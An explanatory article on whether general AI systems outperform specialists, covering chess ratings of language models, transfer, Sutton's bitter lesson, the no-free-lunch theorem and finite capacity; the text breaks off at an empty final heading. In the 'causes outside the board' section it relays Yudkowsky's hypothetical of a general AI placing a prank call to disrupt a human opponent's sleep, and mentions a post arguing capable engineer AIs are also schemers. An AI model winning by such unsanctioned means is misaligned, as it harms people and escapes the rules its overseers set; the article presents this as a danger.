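# Whether a General AI System Beats Specialists in Their Own Domain

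## What it means for a general system to beat a specialist

A general AI system can perform, or learn to perform, tasks in many unrelated domains without being rebuilt for each one. A specialist is a system designed, trained or tuned for a single domain, such as chess or protein design. General systems cover more domains by definition, but researchers disagree about whether they also outperform specialists in the specialists' own domains, or eventually will. The question matters for risk because many of the gravest worries about AI concern highly general systems, and society might be able to get the benefits of advanced AI from narrow systems alone. That looks feasible if specialists stay ahead. If general systems overtake them everywhere, a society that forgoes general systems also forgoes the best tools for medicine and engineering.

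In chess, for example, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, tested several AI systems against the same eight chess engines, with four games against each, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale chess players use to rank one another. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, a general-purpose chatbot, was rated 2201, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol 2071. The paper's rating for a neural network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that only plays chess, is 2987, as reported in Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026). A player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect an average score of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) per game, so Gemini, rated 786 points below the Leela network, could expect to take about one point from a hundred games against it.

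One specialist won easily, but another in the same contest, C1-4B, lost all 32 of its games. C1-4B is a small language model trained specifically on chess, so someone could also cite this experiment to argue that general systems beat specialists.

The ratings are rough, since thirty-two games is a small sample and C1-4B's rating of 514 seems to be just what the method assigns to any entrant that loses every game. *CHSM8* (2026), which presents a different chess model, puts C1-4B at about 1110 after 1,000 games against a weakened version of the engine Stockfish. Newer chatbots still trail the engines. In November 2026 the public leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating, estimated from real results using Glicko-2* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243, GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867, compared with 2357 for the engine it uses as a fixed reference point. Gemini's rating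 is based on 13 games and its margin of error extends up to 2449, so it may already have caught that engine, though not the Leela network.

### Breadth, transfer and superiority

Arguments about general systems often run together three claims that can be true or false separately.

One claim is about breadth, that a single system can do many things, and this is now easy to demonstrate. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had the same general models play chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles and lying, with no extra training for any of them. A chess engine can't play the other two. But being able to play a game doesn't mean playing it well, and purpose-built programs had reached superhuman strength at both chess and poker years earlier.

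*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI that can do a task out of the box from AI that can learn to do it, and treats the range of tasks as a separate question. A system that plays chess on request and one that needs a week's practice first could both count as general, though they would play very differently on the first day.

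Transfer occurs when learning in one domain improves performance in another. A system can be broad without it. For example, a system that sends chess questions to a chess program and tax questions to a separate tax program would look general from the outside, but training the tax program would not improve its chess.

The disputed claim is superiority, meaning that the general system beats the specialist at the specialist's own task. Neither breadth nor transfer implies superiority, because the help from other domains may be too small to make up for the specialist's concentration. More general ability also doesn't reliably bring more skill in a given domain. On the chess leaderboard, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model from September 2023, is rated 1643, while GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is rated no higher than 523 at any setting.

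### How a model learns a domain

Most of the systems in these contests are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters; the Leela chess network has 240 million. A training program sets the parameters by giving the network an example, comparing its output with the desired one, and adjusting each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with many examples. The network's ability to play chess comes from these small corrections rather than from chess principles that someone wrote into the parameters.

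A large language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage of text. When it gives the real next token too low a probability, the training program corrects it. Because people write about nearly everything, getting better at prediction means learning grammar, geography, some arithmetic and a fair number of chess games. Once trained, the model answers a question by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

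Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on material from one domain or task. One example is Queen, a hybrid that was the main product of the Princeton chess project. Bhaskar and colleagues took SmolLM3-3B, a small general language model with little chess in its training, and connected it to the Leela network through new layers. They first trained those layers on questions about where the pieces stand and what they can do. Training continued on about 8,400 worked explanations of chess positions written by GPT-5.6-Sol, after which the hybrid was rated 1782. In each of seven further rounds, Queen analysed the positions arising from its own candidate moves, another language model merged those analyses into one explanation, and Queen trained on the explanations that passed a check against Stockfish. The rating rose to 2697, although *CHSM8* gives 2354 from 200 games.

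Reinforcement learning can improve both specialist and general systems. It needs no examples of the right answer, only a way to score the system's attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way, by playing against itself, and surpassed the strongest engines that relied on hand-written rules for judging positions. AI companies now also use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of general language models. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 language models against an opponent that picked its moves at random. Models with special training for reasoning won 45.4 percent of their games on average, while the rest won 0.7 percent. Reinforcement learning doesn't explain the whole gap, because some of it comes from the extra text that reasoning models produce before each move.

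### Domains and what carries over between them

A domain is a family of tasks with a shared subject and a shared measure of success. Chess is a domain because every task concerns the same game and success is measured by winning. *Specialized Decision Models vs. General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) tests Jev, a model built to choose among a fixed set of answers rather than write free text. Jev was a reasonable substitute for general models on some tasks, but it finished behind all 19 models in the comparison on MathQA, a set of mathematics questions. Jev specialises in a question format that can cover any subject, which is not a domain under this definition. Its last place on MathQA is therefore weak evidence about how a system specialised in mathematics would perform.

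Transfer means improvement in one domain that comes from learning in another. A model that has learned Spanish will need fewer examples to learn Italian. Far transfer is the same effect between domains that seem to have little in common. For example, practice at finding bugs in computer programs might make a model better at finding flaws in legal arguments. Transfer between Spanish and Italian is unsurprising, but people disagree about far transfer because a general system's advantage over a specialist would have to come largely from subjects the specialist never studied.

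Training on some tasks can also make a model worse at another, an effect called negative transfer. A chess model trained on a variant in which pawns may move backwards could well get worse at ordinary chess. Goldfeder and colleagues give two mechanisms. Tasks can compete for limited room in the parameters, or they can push the same parameters in opposite directions. The risk exists even within chess. When Bhaskar and colleagues moved their model on to harder questions about the board, they kept mixing in a small share of the easier ones so that it would not forget them.

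### Four ways to run the contest

Suppose everyone agrees on the domain and on how to score it. The result can still depend on what the organisers hold equal.

One way to compare the two systems is to give them the same computing power, number of parameters and amount of training data. The specialist uses all of these on one domain, while the general system spreads them over many. This comparison is closest to what the theoretical arguments are about, but clean examples are scarce. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a small model trained only on 60,000 synthetic examples from one branch of mechanical engineering. The obvious comparison would be with a general model of similar size, fine-tuned on the same examples, but the paper leaves that test to future work. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) equalises resources only in part. It compares a very large general model with a biology specialist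 that learned from the same underlying biological data. On one protein task, the general model scored 78.14 and the specialist scored 2.57, but the general model was also much bigger, so the result can't separate the value of breadth from the value of size.

A hospital choosing software wants to compare the best existing system of each kind, however unequal their budgets. But the quality of the best existing specialist depends on how much work people have put into the domain. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that the Stockfish project tests more than 10,000 possible improvements to its chess engine a year, and that 14 months of this work added about 46 Elo points. Few domains get this much attention. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about experimental evidence, 24 general models averaged 37.3 percent and four science specialists averaged 25.0 percent. The paper cautions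 that the models also differed in size and training. With only four specialists, the best of which scored 29.0 percent, the result may reflect the particular specialists that exist more than the effect of specialisation.

Cost per answer also matters. A game with GPT-5.6-Sol often cost the Princeton team more than $15. Extra computation makes specialists stronger too. *CHSM8* reports that a chess model called ChessLFM gains about 310 Elo points when it searches ahead, but takes roughly 30 times as long per move. A rating is therefore hard to interpret without a price, and prices change quickly. On the chess leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, is rated 2178 and costs $3.95 a game. Gemini 4 Carbon, which came out nine months later, is rated slightly higher and costs 35 cents a game.

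The remaining comparison measures one model before and after specialisation. This removes most of the differences between rival systems, provided that specialisation involves only training. Queen's specialisation also added the Leela network, a chess specialist, to a language model. When its makers repeated the early stages of training with a written list of the pieces in place of that network, the rating fell from 1782 to the floor of 514. Most of the early strength therefore depended on the Leela network, and chess training alone had done little for the language model.

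An invented example shows how the winner can change. A museum wants to identify moths from photographs. It trained its own specialist system on 100,000 labelled pictures, and that system is right 90 percent of the time and costs a hundredth of a cent per picture. A large commercial chatbot is right 94 percent of the time and costs two cents per picture.

| Comparison | General system | Specialist | Winner |
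|---|---|---|---|
| Equal training resources | 71% (a small general model built on the museum's budget) | 90% | Specialist |
| Best existing system of each kind | 94% | 90% | General system |
| Equal cost per answer | 82% (the best chatbot available at a hundredth of a cent) | 90% | Specialist |
| One model before and after specialisation | 94% (the large chatbot as sold) | 97% (the same chatbot, fine-tuned on the museum's pictures) | Specialist |

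The results could easily have been different. If the museum had had only 500 labelled moths, its specialist would have had little to learn from, and a general model given the same moths might have won because of what it had already learned about butterflies and beetles. The fine-tuned chatbot in the last row could support either side. It is a specialist by definition, since the museum tuned it for one domain, but its lead over the museum's original model probably comes mostly from its general training.

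The organisers also have to decide whether the general system may use specialist tools. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ruled them out because a chatbot with access to Stockfish can play as well as Stockfish by copying its moves. Requiring the chatbot to write its own engine would be a fairer test of what it can do alone. So far it is also a harder test, since the strongest engines that AI coding agents wrote for *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) reached about 2100 Elo, compared with 3500 or more for the leading engines.

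## The case that the general system wins

Bees build hives and beavers build dams, both by instinct. A human can study both and design a far bigger dam with a honeycomb structure inside. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used this comparison in *Artificial General Intelligence* to explain what is unusual about human minds, and a longer article on general intelligence develops it into a full argument. The longer article first appeared on Arbital, an online encyclopedia project that ended in 2017. Its pages later moved to the forum LessWrong, where *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* lists the article among Yudkowsky's writings from about 2015 to 2017. Other people also wrote for Arbital, but the article shares so much wording with *Artificial General Intelligence* that there is little doubt he wrote it.

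Humans share about 95 percent of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large, yet humans have learned to do algebra, drive cars and build skyscrapers. Natural selection can't have prepared anyone for algebra, because no distant ancestor had a use for it. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains have an unknown number of features that let them learn a huge range of domains without an instinct for each. An artificial system with the same capacity could learn domains that its designers never thought about. He treats differences between people, which psychologists summarise with the g factor, as much weaker evidence.

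A general system doesn't win everywhere, and Yudkowsky gives a counterexample himself. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and a good one is practically impossible to run backwards. Suppose someone picks a long random string, publishes its hash, and writes a tiny program with the string stored inside. The program can output the string at once. No general intelligence that fits inside the physical universe could work out the string without inspecting the program or tricking it. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a fallacy to conclude from such cases that human versatility is nothing special.

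Engineering and medicine are harder cases, because a specialist there has had every chance to prepare. The Arbital pages give three reasons a general system might still win. The domains may share hidden subproblems, the general system may know about causes the specialist leaves out, or it may be able to write a specialist's algorithms for itself.

### Hidden subproblems

Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine an ancient Greek who knows nothing about the brain. To the Greek, captaining a ship and forging iron look unrelated, and being good with a spear doesn't make someone good with a sword and shield. Someone who knows a little neuroscience might notice that all four activities involve plans made of smaller practised routines, plus rapid correction of movements that go wrong. The cerebral cortex may handle the plans and the cerebellum the corrections. A species with a better cortex and cerebellum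 would then be better at all four, even if practising with a spear didn't improve anyone's swordsmanship. Yudkowsky calls this story hugely oversimplified, but it illustrates what he means by deep similarity between tasks that look different.

People are born with a cortex, which makes the story harder to apply to AI, because designers can give a specialist the same equipment as a general system. A chess program and a chatbot, for example, can both be large neural networks. So hidden subproblems favour the general system only if it learns to solve them by practising in other domains and the specialist can't learn to solve them equally well in its own.

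An invented dialogue about cars illustrates how the skills needed for different tasks can overlap. Someone proposes to make AI safe by building one that knows how to do good things but not bad things. Yudkowsky replies that this is like asking for an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. The other speaker sees no reason why the two abilities should go together, and expects a blue-car specialist to be more efficient. But driving any blue car requires coping with whatever roads and traffic it meets, and a system that can do that can also drive a red car. Specialising in blue cars would therefore gain nothing and lose half the available practice.

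The opposite extreme, that even tic-tac-toe requires a mind general enough to do anything a human can, is plainly false, because the game has fewer than 6,000 legal positions and a program can look up the best move in each. The serious disagreements are about cases in between, such as whether an AI could be a superhuman engineer and still understand very little about human psychology.

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a LessWrong post, argues that there can't be a genius engineer who isn't also a genius schemer. On this view, general intelligence is binary, and any system that has it is qualitatively more capable than every system that lacks it. The view is hard to test because its supporters can explain any defeat of a current chatbot by saying that the chatbot doesn't yet have general intelligence. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds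 It, the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats generality as a matter of degree and acknowledges that nobody has a mature theory of it.

Yudkowsky also expects people to underestimate how much tasks have in common, because the differences between a ship and an anvil are easier to see than the mental work shared in making them. Learning about the cerebellum makes tasks look more alike, and he argues that further discoveries about intelligence would probably do the same. Anyone who can predict which way evidence will move their beliefs should move them already. That principle is sound, but its application here is doubtful, because some discoveries have made tasks look less alike. As Yudkowsky himself mentions, some people seriously predicted that superhuman Go would require general AI, and then a program that could only play Go managed it.

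Even when tasks overlap, the benefit has to exceed what the general system loses by spreading its training over many domains. Suppose two systems can each train on a million examples, and an example from another domain is a tenth as useful as one from the target domain. The specialist uses all million on the target. The general system uses 100,000 there and 900,000 elsewhere, which is equivalent to only 100,000 + 0.1 × 900,000 = 190,000 target examples. With equal numbers of training examples, it would lose whenever examples from other domains were less useful than those from the target domain.

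Now suppose that only 50,000 target examples exist. The specialist can train only on those, while the general system can add 950,000 examples from elsewhere, for a total worth 145,000 target examples. The exchange rate wouldn't stay constant, since the thousandth picture of the same moth adds less information than the first. Outside examples may therefore become the better choice before the target examples run out.

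If Yudkowsky is right about hidden subproblems, a system with the same amount of target training should perform better in the target domain if it also trains in other domains. The improvement should be large enough to beat specialists mainly where target examples are scarce or repetitive. It should be close to zero in small closed domains like tic-tac-toe.

### Causes outside the board

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, planned only in terms of legal moves. The result of a real match also depends on the players' sleep, the prize money, the computers and many other things. Yudkowsky describes how a general AI might use them. It learns that its opponent is human, that tired humans play worse, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls, so it makes a prank call the night before the match. The AI needs all of this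 knowledge, because knowing about phones wouldn't help it here if it didn't also know about sleep.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes the general pattern as reasoning backwards from a goal. To bring about Z, the system finds a Y that causes Z, then an X that causes Y, and so on, even if each step belongs to a different field. Drawing on other fields can matter even in tic-tac-toe, where no strategy within the rules improves on perfect play, because a real opponent might accept a bribe or be easy to distract.

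A Go federation would consider the phone call cheating. If success in the domain means winning through legal moves alone, the call doesn't count and the general system has no advantage. But if any means of getting the winning position is allowed, the domain was always larger than Go, and AlphaGo specialised in only part of it. The example also shows a danger, because the knowledge that makes the system more capable gives it ways to win that nobody wanted.

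Wider knowledge can also help in innocent ways. Suppose a specialist program forecasts wheat harvests from weather and soil records. If the government banned wheat exports one spring and farmers planted less, a general system that reads the news could lower its forecast immediately, while the specialist would go on predicting from weather and soil. The specialist's engineers could add export policy to its data once they thought of it, and the two systems might be equally accurate the next year. The general system keeps its advantage only where new causes keep appearing or where there are too many to list beforehand.

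So the more an outcome depends on facts outside the specialist's data, the better general systems should do relative to specialists. Wider knowledge should not help in a chess match between two programs, where only the moves affect the result. It might help somewhat in diagnosing a patient and a great deal in running a company. If specialists kept winning at such open-ended work, even against general systems with full access to the surrounding facts, that would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's argument.

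### Writing its own specialised algorithms

Human programmers work with brains that evolved for other purposes. Yudkowsky suggests that they are so bad at programming partly because they have to use areas like the visual cortex to represent programs. An AI that could rewrite its own code might give itself algorithms designed for programming, and then easily produce bug-free software. People can't do the same, because evolution takes far longer than a lifetime to add a new area to the cortex.

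Self-improvement could make an AI general even if different domains had nothing in common. An AI that was good enough at programming might add an algorithm for chess, then one for protein design, then one for accounting, and none would need to help with the others. *Advanced agent properties* therefore treats self-improvement and general intelligence as separate properties. Self-improvement may require some general intelligence to begin with, but nobody has established this.

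It also becomes harder to say who has won. The concept of general intelligence may be too simple, according to *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, another LessWrong post. A commenter guessed that the closest thing to it might be a module for acquiring skills, which would produce a more specialised module for each domain without being generally intelligent itself. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Levels of organization in general intelligence*, had earlier described general intelligence as a large system of interdependent, specialised parts. If general systems work this way, one could beat a specialist by containing a better specialist. Those who think focus wins and those who think generality wins could then both claim the result.

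A general system's efficiency matters a great deal. If it could build an excellent chess engine only by using a thousand times the computing power that went into Stockfish, people would have no reason to stop using Stockfish. Yudkowsky accounts for this by making the central role of general intelligence depend partly on whether a general system can develop specialised algorithms without an impractical amount of computation or data.

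The argument therefore predicts that general systems should improve sharply in a domain when they have time to build tools for it. With resources similar to those of the specialist's makers, they should also be able to build tools about as good as the specialist.

### The bitter lesson

Supporters of general systems also appeal to the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years, general methods that exploit growing computing power have ended up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge of a domain. In his account, researchers tend to plan as if computing power were fixed, but its cost keeps falling, and vastly more becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies researchers, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up learning or search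 (generating, evaluating and choosing among possible actions).

In the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract in a speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Computer Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with learning by self-play added to search. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by hand.

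The history was a bit messier than this. Deep Blue also judged positions with elaborate rules that its engineers tuned with grandmasters' help. Sutton notes that vision networks still have some built-in structure, such as convolution, which makes a network look for the same pattern in every part of an image. But later research has mostly supported him. The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a review of 20 years of papers from CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, which found "a strong adherence" to his principles. It also cites a study of reinforcement learning in which general techniques for stabilising training significantly outperformed improvements specific to that field.

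Sutton's lesson is about general methods, and every winner on his list worked in a single domain, so the lesson doesn't directly imply that general systems will beat specialists. A chess team could follow it fully, spend its entire budget on self-play, and still build a system that only plays chess. DeepMind used one learning procedure to create AlphaZero's versions for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it trained a separate network for each.

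The step from general methods to general systems needs another premise, and the most plausible one is about data. Self-play gives a chess program as many games as its owners can pay for, but a program that diagnoses a rare disease is limited by the number of patients. Once it has learned what it can from their records, more computing power does little good unless it can train on something else, which would start to make it a general system. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks within what range of problems Sutton's insight holds. For the contest between general systems and specialists, a lot probably depends on whether a domain can generate its own training data. Where it can, Sutton's lesson implies that specialists that rely on hand-written knowledge will struggle, but it gives no reason to expect that specialists that learn at scale will lose.

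### How far the human example reaches

Human success is the main evidence for the power of generality. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* uses the examples of a peregrine falcon, which dives at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale, which can descend miles below the surface. Humans have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale, but only inside machines, and those machines are specialists, since a submersible can't fly. This is strong evidence that general minds can build winning specialists, but much weaker evidence that they can win without them.

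Yudkowsky and Soares accept that unaided people can't match the best chess programs. Their story about two newcomers to a town may also favour specialists more than they intended. Alice memorises the route to each place she visits, while Beth studies the map. Beth has to spend more time planning, but she copes much better with unfamiliar trips and can work out how to avoid traffic. But Alice may well be faster on the routes she has memorised, so she would win in a domain that consists of the same few routes every day.

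The comparison with chimpanzees has a different weakness, which is that chimpanzees were never specialists in algebra whom humans then overtook. They are less versatile learners, and the comparison suggests that a more versatile learner does better in domains that are new to both. *Evolution of Domain-Generality*, a paper in evolutionary psychology, similarly calls general mechanisms "fallible but powerful tools" in uncertain, novel environments. But animals can be very hard to beat at problems their ancestors faced for millions of years. Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, buries pine seeds in thousands of places each autumn and finds a large share of them months later, which few people could do without writing the places down.

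Yudkowsky himself warns against confusing generality with a level of performance. Humans have both general intelligence and special abilities that evolution added for running, throwing stones and outwitting one another. An AI could have general intelligence without those special abilities, and be able to learn almost anything while remaining worse than people at all of it.

The human example may better support a claim about timing. Evolution produced astrophysicists without selecting for astrophysics, because it happened on a general solution first. Engineers might likewise find it easier to build one general reasoner than a separate narrow system for each science. General systems would then lead in many fields simply because nobody had built a good specialist, even if one were possible.

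The anthropologist Joseph Henrich raises a more basic doubt in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that humans owe their success less to individual brainpower than to culture, the stock of tools and techniques that people copy from one another and improve over generations. Clever people without local knowledge often do terribly. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died in a part of the Australian interior where Aboriginal people lived successfully. They had been eating nardoo, a fern the local people also ate, but hadn't learned the full method of preparing it safely. Henrich also discusses an experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues that compared two-and-a-half-year-old children with chimpanzees. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tests of space, quantity and causality, but far better on tests of learning from others.

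If Henrich is right, the moon landing is a less impressive example of general problem-solving than it first appears. The people who built the rockets drew on centuries of mathematics and metallurgy, and many were by then specialists who had spent their careers on rockets.

Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn algebra, so the human brain must contribute something, even if it is mostly a talent for absorbing culture. That seems right, but it leaves open how much of an AI's generality would come from its learning algorithm and how much from the range of its training data. If it comes mostly from the algorithm, a general AI should do well even in domains where it has seen very little data. If it comes mostly from the data, the AI should be strong in domains people have written a lot about and weak in others.

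Language models train on a large part of the written record, so in one sense they start with more accumulated culture than any person has. Henrich's objection is therefore weaker against them than against a mind that has to work everything out from scratch. But the makers of a specialist system can use the same record, and those who fine-tune a general model already do.

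## The case that the specialist wins

Goldfeder and colleagues also begin with the human example, but they argue the opposite, that people aren't general at all. The group includes Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. They say that evolution made humans good at what they needed to survive in the physical world, and that people mistake this for generality because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but writing a program that beats him is no longer especially difficult. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

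Carlsen's weakness against computers is poor evidence that breadth weakens performance, though, because he has spent most of his life specialising in chess. In The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun himself explains that people don't have enough memory to search the tree of possible moves. That hardware limit would probably hold Carlsen back even if he had never learned anything but chess.

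Their main argument is that any real system has limited energy, computing power and parameters, so whatever it uses for one task is unavailable for others. If a better result on a task is possible, a system that concentrates on that task should usually improve more than one that also has to cover unrelated tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues find the same pattern in ecology. An animal that can live in many environments has some traits suited to each, but never the ideal combination for any one of them. Koalas live on eucalyptus leaves that would poison most mammals. A raccoon eats almost anything but would do badly on eucalyptus. The researchers expect competition to affect AI similarly, because customers will neglect models that are too expensive or too inaccurate in the domains that matter.

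*Immediate Thoughts* (2026), a blog post about the paper, objects that organisms face limits that AI doesn't. A koala can't grow a second stomach to eat grass, but engineers can give an AI more computing power or a new architecture. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* made a similar case for specialists in 2014, and its comments raised the objection that if narrow minds were better, evolution would already have filled the world with species specialised for the jobs that humans do. This objection seems weaker, because no species could have evolved for chemical engineering before there were chemical plants.

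The paper's main example is a system that has to both predict how proteins fold and fold laundry. The paper predicts that this system would do worse at proteins than a specialist like DeepMind's AlphaFold, and worse at laundry than a laundry robot. That is plausible, but partly because the two tasks have so little in common. A laundry robot that also had to make beds would get extra practice with cloth, and might fold shirts better as a result.

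### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues support their argument with the no-free-lunch theorem, which they summarise as the claim that no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem. The summary is fair, but the theorem supports the case for specialists much less than it seems to.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider a finite set of inputs and a finite set of possible values. A problem is a function *f* that gives each input a value. A search algorithm is a rule that looks at the inputs it has tried so far, and at their values, and chooses a new input to try. Let *d* be the sequence of values it has seen after trying *m* different inputs. Then for any two algorithms *a* and *b*,

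∑ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = ∑ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where both sums run over every possible function *f*. Any measure of performance that depends only on the values seen therefore has the same average for both algorithms. An algorithm that picks inputs at random has that average too.

Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three inputs, so there are 2³ = 8 possible functions. The goal is to find an input with the value 1 in as few tries as possible. Algorithm A tries the inputs from left to right, and algorithm B tries them from right to left.

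| Values of the three inputs | Tries needed by A | Tries needed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | never succeeds | never succeeds |
| 0 0 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 1 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each algorithm succeeds on the first try for four functions, on the second for two and on the third for one. B is faster on 001 and 011, but A is faster by the same amounts on 100 and 110. An algorithm that starts in the middle gets the same totals.

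Prediction, which is closer to what neural networks do, works the same way. Suppose a system sees the first two values and has to guess the third. Whatever it sees, two of the eight functions remain possible, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so every way of guessing is right exactly half the time on average.

None of this gives specialists an advantage, because a specialist's average over all possible problems is the same as a general system's. Under the theorem, an algorithm that beats its rivals on some problems must do worse on others. But a general system could beat every specialist at chess, medicine and engineering and do worse only on problems that are pure noise, which nobody wants to solve.

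*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives an example that shows how strange it would be to choose methods by the uniform average. Researchers often use cross-validation, which means comparing several learning algorithms on data held back from training and picking the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation means picking the one that does worst. Averaged uniformly over all possible problems, the two procedures perform equally well, so anyone who gave up on general systems because of the theorem would also have to give up on choosing algorithms by testing them.

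### Structure that real problems share

If the values in the example can never fall from left to right, only 000, 001, 011 and 111 are possible. Algorithm B now finds a 1 on its first try whenever there is one, while A needs two tries on average. A system that always guesses that the third value will equal the second is right for three of the four functions.

According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, when all the functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms have the same average if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling the values of any function in the set among its inputs always produces another function in the set. The four functions above fail this test, because shuffling 001 can produce 010, which is not one of them. Only 15 of the 255 non-empty subsets of the eight functions pass, and the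 proportion becomes negligible for larger problems.

The counting proves little by itself, since real sets of problems aren't drawn at random. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) makes the same objection to a related argument. But real examples support the same conclusion as the counting. If someone shuffled the heights on a map of Switzerland, Alpine peaks would stand next to lake shores all over the country. No real country looks like that, and a hiker looking for the highest peak can usually make progress by walking uphill.

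Wolpert agrees that real problems aren't uniformly distributed, as he and Macready did in 1997. They argue that structure helps an algorithm only if the algorithm matches it. In the example, a system that always guesses the opposite of the second value would be right for only one function in four. An algorithm's expected performance is the average of its performance on each problem, weighted by how likely that problem is, so it does well if it is good at the problems that are likely to come up.

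So a lot depends on whether different domains share structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that they do. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A list of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. At most one string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. An average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely an average over noise.

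Real datasets compress well, and neural networks seem to favour simple patterns even in subjects they weren't designed for. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, into images and trained convolutional networks on them. Those networks were designed for photographs, but the researchers could still prove that they would generalise to new data. GPT-3, an early large language model, preferred simple number sequences to complicated ones, and so did language models whose parameters were still random.

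In reply to earlier work of this kind, Wolpert argues that a preference for simplicity is just another assumption about which problems are likely. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) answers that the uniform distribution is also an assumption, which Wolpert should have to justify. The preference for simplicity at least has some support from the real datasets that can be compressed.

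The experiments support using one kind of network for many subjects, but each network trained on its own dataset. A protein specialist can have the same bias towards simple patterns and train only on proteins, so the theorem doesn't show that either side is right.

### When finite capacity matters

The argument from limited resources is stronger than the theorem because it applies to real problems. Goldfeder and colleagues sometimes put it in an extreme form, in which a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks and has almost none for each. This is a good objection to a system that is supposed to excel at everything computable. It is a weaker objection to a system with a few hundred domains, where the outcome depends on the system's budget and on how much the domains have in common.

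Suppose each of ten domains has a specialist with 100 units of capacity, such as parameters or computing power. A general system also has 100 units. If the domains have nothing in common, it can devote only 10 units to each and loses badly to the specialists.

Now suppose the domains share a common core, such as grammar and arithmetic, and learning it takes 80 units. The general system can spend 80 units on the core and two on each domain, so each domain benefits from 82. It comes much closer but still loses, because the specialist can also learn the core and spend the rest of its budget on one domain. A shared core puts the general system ahead on an equal budget only if the specialist can't learn the core from its own data.

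A larger budget changes this. Without a common core, the general system would need 1,000 units to match the specialists in all ten domains, which is as much as they use together. With a common core, it needs only 280 (80 for the core and 20 for each domain). A company that serves all ten markets could therefore spend 500 units on a general system and beat every specialist with half their combined budget. The owner of a specialist can spend more in response, but only as much as a single domain is worth.

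The extra capacity also has to be useful. If ten units are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, a specialist with a hundred can't do any better. The finite-capacity argument is strongest when more capacity keeps improving the result, the two systems have similar budgets, and the other domains teach little that helps in this one.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes a hypothetical world that is harsher on general systems. Minds there have separate scores for social, spatial and scientific ability, and their power is the product of the three. Minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised mind is the most powerful. Combining a (100, 5, 5) mind with a (5, 100, 5) mind gives only (21, 21, 5), because the abilities interfere with one another. The combined mind has a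 power of 2,205, less than either had alone. These numbers are made up, and it would take experiments on negative transfer to show whether real abilities interfere this badly.

Goldfeder and colleagues add an argument about planning. Finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case. A specialist can avoid the worst cases by restricting the situations it handles. For example, a program that only plans delivery routes can assume that the roads won't move. But a general system can restrict the problem in the same way once it recognises that it is planning a delivery.

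### Specialists inside a general model

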